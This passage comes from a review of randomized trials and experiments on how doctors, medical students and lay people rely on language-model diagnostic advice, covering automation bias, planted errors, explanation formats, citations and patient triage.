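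This result is weak evidence against the worry about anchoring, because GPT-4 did well on these cases, and doctors who anchor on a model that is usually right will usually gain. Anchoring would do harm when the model is wrong, and the trial had few such cases. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 studies of medical AI in general, found that clinicians gained more from seeing the AI's output together with the case than from judging the case first. The same caveat applies to that finding.

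After the second opinion, doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12, nearly always by one point out of four. About 97% of the doctors in the second-opinion group said the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. They almost certainly include some whose answers got worse.

### How much good advice doctors take

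In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5, and recorded what doctors thought before and after they saw its suggestions. The 97 participants were mostly kidney specialists in France. They could name three diagnoses for each difficult case, and the correct one was among them 57.5% of the time with GPT-5 and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone listed the correct diagnosis 77.1% of the time.

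In 178 cases, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these, a RAIR of 48%, and kept a wrong answer in the other 93. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. This doesn't mean RSR was 99%, because the 69 appear to include cases in which GPT-5 agreed with the doctor and so could not have misled them. Still, under-reliance led to far more wrong answers than over-reliance did.

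Two features of the trial complicate the comparison between the groups. Doctors without GPT-5 had no other references to consult, which makes the benefit of GPT-5 look larger than it would be in practice. Also, the doctors with GPT-5 got only 25.4% of cases right before they saw its suggestion, compared with 37.2% in the other group. They had less experience (a median of 10 years against 15), but they may also have put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise. If so, asking doctors to answer before they see the suggestion gives less protection than it seems to.

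The table brings the four trials together. Their cases and scoring differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Trial | Model | Doctors | With the model | Without it | Model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 50 | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, treatment | GPT-4 | 92 | 43.0% | 35.7% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 with special instructions | 70 | 85% (model first), 82% (model second) | 75% | 87% |
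| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney disease | GPT-5 | 97 | 57.5% | 37.2% | 77.1% |

Doctors with a model did not score higher than the model alone in any of these trials. There are exceptions elsewhere, such as *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, in which students with a model scored higher than both the model alone and students without one. Written cases also favour the model because somebody has already gathered the relevant facts. The scores of the models alone are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if they worked without doctors.

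### Pooled results

Pooling the access trials does not yet give a precise answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found only two with comparable overall scores for diagnosis or treatment. Clinicians with a model scored 4.88 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 9.12), but the prediction interval, the range where a new study's result would probably fall, ran from −32 to 41 points. In two other studies that measured accuracy, clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is consistent with either a large drop or a large gain in accuracy.

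*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) included more studies, 15 in total, with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. It found a gain of 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29), which would be about 3 points if scores were as spread out as in the treatment trial. The benefit varied a lot between studies. Both analyses predate the GPT-5 trial, so they cover models that doctors have since replaced.

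Sánchez calls the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, and concludes that AI has helped with narrow detection tasks but not with this kind of reasoning. The trials by Everett and colleagues and by Bentegeac and colleagues contradict that. A Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also contradicts it. That trial compared doctors with and without a model after all 60 had received training in AI. Bentegeac and colleagues report that its doctors scored 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, the largest gain among these trials.

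Still, few studies in this literature are randomized trials. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, only 19 of those that used real-world data were randomized trials.

### Planted errors

Researchers tested doctors with faulty AI advice before chatbots became common in medicine. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 randomized study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians vignettes with recommendations from a systematically biased AI system. The biased advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not eliminate the effect. The system was not a chatbot, so it gave the clinicians no written argument that could persuade them or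 that they could check.

Qazi and colleagues, a team in Lahore, applied the design to a language model in the summer of 2025 and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2026. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 Pakistani physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

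Each doctor had 75 minutes for six vignettes. For every case, the doctors could consult a recommendation from GPT-4o as well as ordinary references. Half the doctors got the recommendations as GPT-4o had written them. For the other half, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

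Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes a scoring scheme much like the one in the 2024 diagnosis trial, with points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the top diagnosis and next steps. Doctors whose advice had no planted errors averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice was partly wrong averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time and the second group's 76.1%, an adjusted gap of 18.3 percentage points. The trial had 22 doctors per group instead of the planned 25, but the effect was well above the 8 percentage points it was designed to detect.

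These averages combine three flawed cases with three clean ones. If the groups did equally well on the clean cases, the whole difference comes from the flawed ones, where it would be about 23 points before adjustment. Among doctors who opened the recommendations, it would be about 33 points. Scores also varied much more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7), as one would expect if those doctors did well on some cases and badly on others. But the groups may not have done equally well on the clean cases, because a doctor who spots an error in one recommendation may go on to reject a sound one.

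### What the gap leaves unexplained

Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, but the comparison does not isolate that effect. The other group had good advice, so the doctors given planted errors were at a disadvantage even if they recognised every error. Suppose doctors would score 62% on the three flawed cases without a model and 85% with good advice. Doctors who recognise the bad advice and ignore it would still score 62%, which produces a 23-point gap without anyone being misled. If doctors would instead score 75% unaided, 13 of the 23 points would come from the bad advice and 10 from the lack of good advice.

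Only a third group, working without a model, could have separated the two. In the earlier Pakistani trial, doctors without a model scored 42.6%. If unaided doctors would have done as badly on the cases in the planted-error trial, even the group given flawed advice scored higher with GPT-4o than it would have without it. The two trials had different participants, though, so this is only a possibility.

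The trial also could not test whether the training helped, because both groups had received it. As Sánchez notes, the trial shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect in these doctors, but the effect might have been larger without it. The same researchers later tried a behavioural nudge as a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

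Half of the cases contained a serious error, far more than a doctor would see with a good model. If an error lowers the score by 23 points and occurs in one case in 20, the average loss is only about 1.2 points. That calculation assumes that a rare error does as much harm as a frequent one. It may well do more, because people who monitor a reliable system tend to stop checking it, as Bainbridge described. A doctor who has seen 50 sound recommendations in a row has no good reason to become suspicious, unlike one who has seen three errors in six cases.

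Planted errors also differ from a model's own errors, which tend to occur in cases that are hard for the doctor too. Researchers can plant a mistake in an easy case, where a competent doctor should notice it. But results from trials with planted errors should stay relevant longer than those from access trials. GPT-4o is an old model, but the researchers decided what it got wrong, so its accuracy matters less than how convincing the text was.

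The Lahore doctors seem much easier to mislead than the kidney specialists, who gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion only once. Some of that difference probably comes from the design, because the kidney specialists had to give a diagnosis before they saw GPT-5's, while the Lahore doctors could open the recommendation at once. Expertise could also explain it, since most of the French participants were working in their own specialty and had the knowledge to check a suggestion. The difference may also reflect what was measured, because the Lahore comparison includes the effect of missed help, which does not affect a count of abandoned right answers.

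Research on breast screening, where the AI marks images but writes no argument, provides the comparison the Lahore trial lacked. In a study that Sánchez reviews, ten British readers examined 60 sets of images both with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. So a faulty AI can leave people worse off than no AI. The study was small, and its test set contained unusually many errors.

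Sánchez also describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time and the very experienced ones 46%.

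### When the outcomes contradict the AI

On a ward, doctors can sometimes discover that a system is wrong by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether they do, in two online experiments with 223 physicians. The AI was an invented classifier, again not a chatbot, that labelled each patient as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug for a fictitious disease. The doctors saw 60 patients one at a time, decided whether to give each the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, for everyone.

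In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. A meaningless label led the doctors to treat 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others, whom the drug would have helped equally. The doctors later rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the first group and 51.0 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

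Doctors who followed the labels also produced misleading evidence that the labels were right. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 48% of the rest, only because more of them got the drug. A doctor who counted recoveries would conclude that the classifier worked. To discover the mistake, the doctor had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients, but the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

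The second experiment, with 118 physicians, removed this false confirmation. The drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still treated 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of those labelled barely sensitive. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, but the correct answer was zero for both. They had enough evidence to see this at least for the second group, because they left most of those patients untreated and saw most of the untreated patients recover anyway. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people readily believe a treatment works when both the treatment and recovery are frequent.

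The experiments do not show that the doctors deferred to the classifier because it was an AI. No group received the same labels from another source, and the researchers had earlier found similar results with ordinary internet users when they did not present the labels as an AI's. Sánchez cites another experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The task was also very artificial. The doctors had no medical history, test results or knowledge of the disease to check the label against, and nobody told them whether the classifier had been validated. Many probably assumed it had been, as they would in a hospital.

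In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the doctors how reliable they thought the classifier was and how they felt about AI in general. The researchers had expected the more trusting doctors to follow the labels more closely, but neither opinion measurably affected how the doctors treated the two groups. A hospital that looked for its most over-reliant doctors by asking them how much they trusted AI could therefore easily pick the wrong ones.

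## Experiments on how the model presents its reasoning and sources

Researchers in the trials above varied whether doctors had a model's advice and whether that advice was correct. Few varied how the model presented it, which a developer can easily change. A model can give the same diagnosis alone, at the top of a ranked list, at the end of a step-by-step explanation or with passages from a guideline.

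*Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) describes an early experiment in which three experienced doctors read a language model's explanations of how a diagnosis fitted a patient's complaints. The doctors agreed with the diagnoses more often when they saw the explanations, although they also found errors in 5% to 30% of the model's output. Later researchers looked at right and wrong advice separately, and the results of three of their studies from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, step-by-step explanations helped radiologists. In another, written explanations made lay people easier to mislead. In the third, dermatologists who thought a citation supported the model's answer accepted more of its answers, both right and wrong.

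### Three formats for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from the quiz's options. One group got no advice, and each of the others got advice from GPT-4 in a different format. The experiment ran online in late 2025, but the advice came from an early 2024 version of the model.

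One case involved a woman with a painful right eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and many masses in the liver. She had a melanoma of the eye that had spread. In the short format, GPT-4 named metastatic cancer, probably from a melanoma in the eye, and gave a brief reason. In the differential diagnosis format, it ranked five conditions with a comment on each, putting metastatic carcinoma first and leaving melanoma out. In the step-by-step format, it named metastatic melanoma of the eye and explained which findings pointed to it. The short answers averaged 63 words, and those in the other two formats about 200.

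The last two columns of the results table show ranges because the researchers counted diagnoses with sound explanations separately from those with flawed ones.

| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no advice, in points (95% confidence interval) | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
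| Differential diagnosis | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists given step-by-step explanations did best, 7.2 points ahead of those given short answers and 9.7 points ahead of those given differential diagnoses. GPT-4 alone did better than any group.

### Better explanations or better advice?

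Asking a model to reason step by step can change its answer as well as the presentation. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right in the step-by-step format and 15 in the short one, a difference of 5% of the test. If nearly every radiologist would have missed that extra case without good advice, and 90% of them follow good advice, it would add about 4.5 points to the group's accuracy, more than half of the 7.2-point advantage. The formats may also have been right about different cases, so the change in answers could account for more or less of the advantage than this.

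The problem is worse for the differential diagnosis, where GPT-4's first suggestion was right in only 13 cases. By the same reasoning, three extra right answers could add 13.5 points, more than the whole gap between the two formats. The list contained the right diagnosis in 16 cases, but only radiologists who looked past the first item could benefit from that.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways and got conflicting results. In one analysis, they adjusted for whether each of GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations was correct. The odds of a right answer were then about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step explanations as with short answers (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.5). In the other, they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally good or equally bad in every format. Radiologists got 94.0% of these right with step-by-step explanations,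 95.8% with differential diagnoses, 89.6% with short answers and 77.6% without advice. The advantage of step-by-step explanations over the other formats was no longer statistically significant.

The restricted analysis is a weak test, as Spitzer and colleagues partly acknowledge. Its percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and scores this high leave little room for improvement. GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all of these cases, so we can learn little from the results about whether an explanation helps radiologists catch mistakes. But the results suggest that a differential diagnosis works well enough when its first item is right.

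When the researchers also adjusted for how long the radiologists took, the length of their answers and the length of the advice, the advantage over no advice fell from 12.2 points to 4.6, and the advantage over short answers fell to 2.5. This may overcorrect, because an explanation may help by making a radiologist think for longer.

Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step explanations work because doctors can assess the reasoning and reject bad advice. The comparison with differential diagnoses fits that account, since radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion at least twice as often when it headed a list as when it came with a step-by-step explanation. But they followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with a step-by-step explanation and 25% to 31% of the time with a short answer, so any advantage the explanations had over short answers did not come from helping radiologists resist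 errors.

Errors in the reasoning also mattered less than this account predicts. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists followed 94.0% of the step-by-step answers with flawed explanations and 90.8% of those with sound ones. Doctors who checked every step should have followed the flawed answers less often, although the cases with flawed explanations may have been easier.

The radiologists may have followed wrong differential diagnoses so often for several reasons. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people treat a list as complete and stop looking for alternatives. However, in three of the seven cases where the first item was wrong, the right diagnosis was second, so the order of the list may matter as well as its length. The radiologists may also have reached some of the same wrong answers without the advice. They gave no diagnosis before seeing it, so nobody can calculate their RAIR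 or RSR.

### The same explanations for lay people and doctors

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) prevented the format of the explanation from changing the advice. Their own image classifier labelled photographs of skin. They then gave the label to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and asked it only to explain the label, without revealing whether it was right. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, but the participants took part between March and September 2024.

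The 623 lay participants first learned the usual warning signs of melanoma, such as an irregular border, then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The classifier was right about ten of the 12. All participants who used it saw its label and confidence, and some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, similar images with the same label, or GPT-4V's written reasons. They judged every photograph twice, once with the AI's output in view and once without.

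Their average accuracy was 69.7% without the AI and 75.8% with it. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles; they became hardly any better at spotting melanomas. The table gives the changes in percentage points for both them and the physicians in the study, who had a harder task.

| Shown with the label | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, all images | Physicians' first diagnosis, all images |
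| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

Written reasons helped lay people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Taken separately, the differences from the plain label could be due to chance. But written reasons made accuracy depend more on whether the AI was right, and this combined effect was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035).

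Lay people scored 4.8 points higher with written reasons than with the plain label when the AI was right, and 6.5 points lower when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, lay people would do better with the reasons whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. This calculation unrealistically treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad for the patient.

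Lay people were also poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists had rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people gained more from GPT-4V's text than from an equally poor heat map or set of similar images. In one case, the classifier wrongly labelled a harmless but unusual mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". That may well have been true, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too.

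The instructions to GPT-4V probably made this worse. The researchers told it to list only reasons it was certain of and to say nothing else, so it could not mention features that counted against the label. They acknowledge that the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. A patient who asks a current chatbot about a mole may get a more balanced answer, so the 21-point loss is better evidence about one-sided explanations than about chatbots in general.

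### Did the physicians resist?

The 153 primary care physicians in the study had to name up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma. The classifier was correct about 79% of the time. Wrong labels did not measurably lower the physicians' accuracy, with or without an explanation. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the study by Zewe, gives Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas lay people use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

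This may be right, but the study supports it less strongly than the headline suggests. Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. Together they saw roughly 380 wrong labels, and at that rate they would have diagnosed about 44 of those photographs correctly on their own, so there were few correct diagnoses that the AI could have turned into wrong ones. If the AI led a physician to replace one wrong diagnosis with another, the accuracy figures would not change.

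The physicians' larger problem was under-reliance. With the AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, and their three diagnoses included the right one about 60% of the time. At least a quarter of the classifier's correct labels were therefore missing from their lists. Zewe reports as a finding that they gained most from the plain label and least from written reasons, but the 8-point difference could easily be due to chance. Written reasons did appear to help in one way, by bringing the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy than it was without the AI.

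Xu and colleagues also recruited 320 medical students to compare people with different training on the same task. They defined "deferential" participants as those who were wrong about every photograph the AI got wrong. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13). Students therefore seem to defer more than physicians and less than lay people, although the lay participants had a different and much easier task.

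This measure of deference is flawed when the task is hard. A physician who ignored the AI and got 11.5% of cases right would miss both of two wrongly labelled photographs 78% of the time, and the researchers would then count that physician as deferential. Part of the gap between students and physicians may therefore reflect knowledge of skin disease rather than willingness to overrule an AI. This flaw may also partly explain why the most deferential users were the weakest without help, since anyone who can get a difficult photograph right is by definition not deferential.

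### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to see the AI's output before making their own judgement. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a statement from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu says that people who saw the recommendation first tended to defer to it more, and that the effect was particularly strong in physicians who got written reasons.

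The evidence for this is less clear. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, but the difference was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians given written reasons, it was 19 points higher. The study divided its 153 physicians among eight combinations of format and order, or about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to three or four people. By the second round, when everyone had seen the same information, accuracy did not differ measurably between the two orders for either group.

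The preprint's abstract claimed that outcomes were worse in both groups when the AI was wrong. The final version's abstract, listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*, is suitably cautious and says only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". Everett and colleagues, using a model that was usually right, also found that order had little effect on doctors' overall scores.

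### Citations that seem to support the answer

A citation should be easier to check than an argument, because the reader can open the source. Chanda and colleagues tested this with CORA, a system that searches European dermatology guidelines and a standard textbook. If the passages it finds seem insufficient, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to twice. It then gives the ten best passages to a language model, which answers the question and lists the passages it used. The physician study used Llama-4 Scout, an open model from 2025 that a clinic can run on its own computers.

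The participants were 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave an answer, saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer. They then kept or changed their own answer.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. The study had no group without citations and none that only reconsidered the question, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the citations. CORA was right on 87.5% of the questions that three physicians had rated, so here too the physicians would have done slightly better by always accepting its answer.

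RAIR and RSR both averaged about 64%, but there was a large difference between answers that seemed to have support and answers that did not.

| Physician's view of the citations | Wrong at first, switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | Right at first, kept own answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

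Physicians gave up their own right answer about two times in three when they saw support for a wrong one, and almost never when they saw no support. The RSR figures are based on only 48 decisions, and the confidence interval for the 34.8% is 17% to 53%. The gap is too wide to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

Its cause is also uncertain, because the researchers did not randomly assign the support. Each physician judged how well the passage supported CORA's answer after seeing that answer and just before deciding whether to accept it. A physician may have changed an answer because the passage seemed convincing. But a physician who was already unsure and found CORA's answer persuasive may have judged the passage more supportive for that reason. Physicians often disagreed about whether a particular passage supported an answer, so their judgments could easily have been influenced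 in this way. Some questions may also have had a wrong option so plausible that both CORA and the physician were likely to choose it, whatever the passage said.

Chanda and colleagues argue that when CORA was wrong, no source could truly have supported its answer. This argument assumes the answer key was right. The questions came mainly from public exam collections, and a guideline can contradict the answer to an old exam question. Only 15 answers in that group were abandoned, so a few faulty or outdated entries in the key would noticeably change the result.

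Even taken at face value, the result does not mean that physicians should ignore citations. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters saw support and 65.8% of the time when they did not. In the decisions where physicians saw support, they gained 93 right answers and lost 15, a net gain of 78. If they had been as reluctant to switch as they were without support, they would have gained about 41 and lost about 2, a net gain of about 39. Their greater willingness to accept answers they saw as supported was therefore sensible on average, as long as the lost answers were no more dangerous than the ones they gained.

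The harm comes from cited passages that are about the right disease or drug but do not answer the question. Chanda and colleagues think such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation at all, because it makes the answer look verifiable. They cite an earlier study in which even randomly chosen citations raised lay people's trust in a model's answers.

The conditions in the CORA study were in some ways better than those in ordinary use. The questions came from the 45% for which CORA classified the evidence it had found as sufficient, and software highlighted the relevant sentences. The physicians also had to judge every passage before they could continue, which a busy doctor using a chatbot may not do. But they could not see which guideline or book a passage came from, or look elsewhere for evidence against it.

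Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether apparent support causes people to accept wrong answers. They would randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages.

### Why the results differ

The three studies conflict less than they appear to. None of them clearly shows that a detailed explanation or a citation makes people better at rejecting wrong advice than a plain answer does. Spitzer and colleagues found no such difference between the step-by-step and short formats, and lay people in Xu's study did worse with written reasons. Chanda and colleagues did not include plain answers for comparison. Average accuracy rose in all three studies because the advice was right about 80% to 87% of the time.

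Some of the remaining difference probably comes from how much readers know about the particular question, rather than from their general expertise. Chanda's dermatologists got 70.8% of their questions right unaided, almost the same as the 69.7% that Xu's lay participants scored on moles, and they were about as easy to mislead. They abandoned 17 (35%) of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. If the lay participants would have got about 70% of the wrongly labelled moles right unaided, their 21-point loss when shown written reasons means they gave up about 30% of their right answers. This comparison is rough because those moles may have been harder than average. Still, specialists may need as much protection on questions that are hard for them as lay people need on easy ones.

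Whether readers can check the reasoning also seems to matter, although confirming a fact does not confirm the conclusion drawn from it. A lay person can see that the two halves of a mole do not match, and a dermatologist can see that a passage concerns the right drug, but neither observation establishes the answer. Spitzer's radiologists had more useful explanations to check, because GPT-4 generated its reasons together with its diagnosis, and every wrong diagnosis in the step-by-step format came with a flawed explanation. GPT-4V only generated explanations for labels it was given, so its text contained few clues that a label was wrong.

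The order of presentation is probably the least important reason the results differ. The radiologists in Spitzer's study saw the advice with the case and rejected most of the wrong step-by-step diagnoses. The dermatologists in Chanda's study always answered before seeing the advice, and still gave up most of their right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Answering first may reduce anchoring, but it does not help a doctor who is then convinced by evidence for a wrong answer.

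## Experiments with patients and the public

The doctors in the trials above started from a case that somebody had already written up. Patients who consult a chatbot at home have to describe the case themselves, judge the answer with little medical knowledge and then decide whether to seek care. Many experiments cover only one of these steps. Their results are easy to misread, because people can rate a chatbot's answer highly without making a better decision.

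### Judging a finished answer

In the simplest experiments, people rate a text. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a telemedicine site, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025, but GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is far weaker than the chatbots patients use now. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and the rest as low. They then ran three experiments with about 100 lay people each. Every participant read ten questions, each with an answer from a doctor or from GPT-3.

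In the first experiment, participants guessed who had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. They were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones. In the second, participants rated the answers without knowing the source. They considered 95% of GPT-3's high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of its low-accuracy answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. They also imagined themselves as the patient and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to follow the advice. The averages, in the same order, were 4.00, 3.85 and 3.68, and the differences could be due to chance.

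The doctors' answers were a weak standard for comparison. They were quick replies on a website, some with spelling mistakes and unexplained jargon, and participants found them harder to understand than GPT-3's. The "low accuracy" category also included answers for which three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers may have been doubtful rather than dangerous. The comparison between GPT-3's high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers is more worrying, because accuracy made so little difference to how people saw them. Average trust was 4.26 out of 5 for the high-accuracy answers and 4.06 for the low-accuracy ones.

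Length cannot explain these ratings, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. Current chatbots usually write much longer answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without making the answers more accurate. If the same holds for medical advice, people may rate a current chatbot's wrong answers even more generously.

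A confident or personal tone may have a similar effect, though the evidence from patients and the public is mostly anecdotal. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues interviewed 24 people as they used ChatGPT or a symptom-checking app. Some trusted the advice more when it seemed tailored to them or the exchange felt social, and some criticized generic replies. In a later trial at Oxford, one participant justified a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

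### The same advice under different labels

In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told each participant that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI or from a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of the true source. The label made little difference overall. Participants trusted GPT-3's high-accuracy answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, but the doctor label did not measurably increase trust in its low-accuracy answers. With only about 33 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects.

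*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 people. Everyone read the same advice to a patient, but some were told it came from a physician, some from an AI and some from a physician using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought an AI was involved, even alongside a physician. A doctor who mentions consulting a chatbot may therefore lose some of a patient's trust, even if the advice is good.

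Doctors may have the same bias. In Shekar's study, six physicians rated the answers without knowing the source and found GPT-3's about as accurate as the doctors'. Three others who knew the source rated GPT-3's clearly lower. But the researchers did not randomly assign the physicians, so the two groups may simply have had different standards.

These experiments measure attitudes, and a lower rating in a survey does not mean that people would reject an AI's advice. Millions of people ask ChatGPT questions knowing that an AI is answering. Experience also does not necessarily make people better at judging how far to trust an AI. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 lay people saw 15 predictions from a skin-lesion classifier, which was not a language model, and their trust did not match its performance any better as they saw more predictions.

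### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what people decide after a whole conversation with a language model. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten invented scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Others described gallstones, pneumonia and a common cold. The scenarios mixed the symptoms with details of the person's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

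For each scenario, participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers counted an answer about conditions as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' lists.

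The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 (an open model from Meta), Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the internet) or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

Participants in each of the three chatbot groups named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of their answers, compared with 47% in the control group, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. The chatbot groups chose the right level of care at most 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

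The models did much better alone. The table compares their answers to the full scenario with what they mentioned when a participant described it.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
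| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

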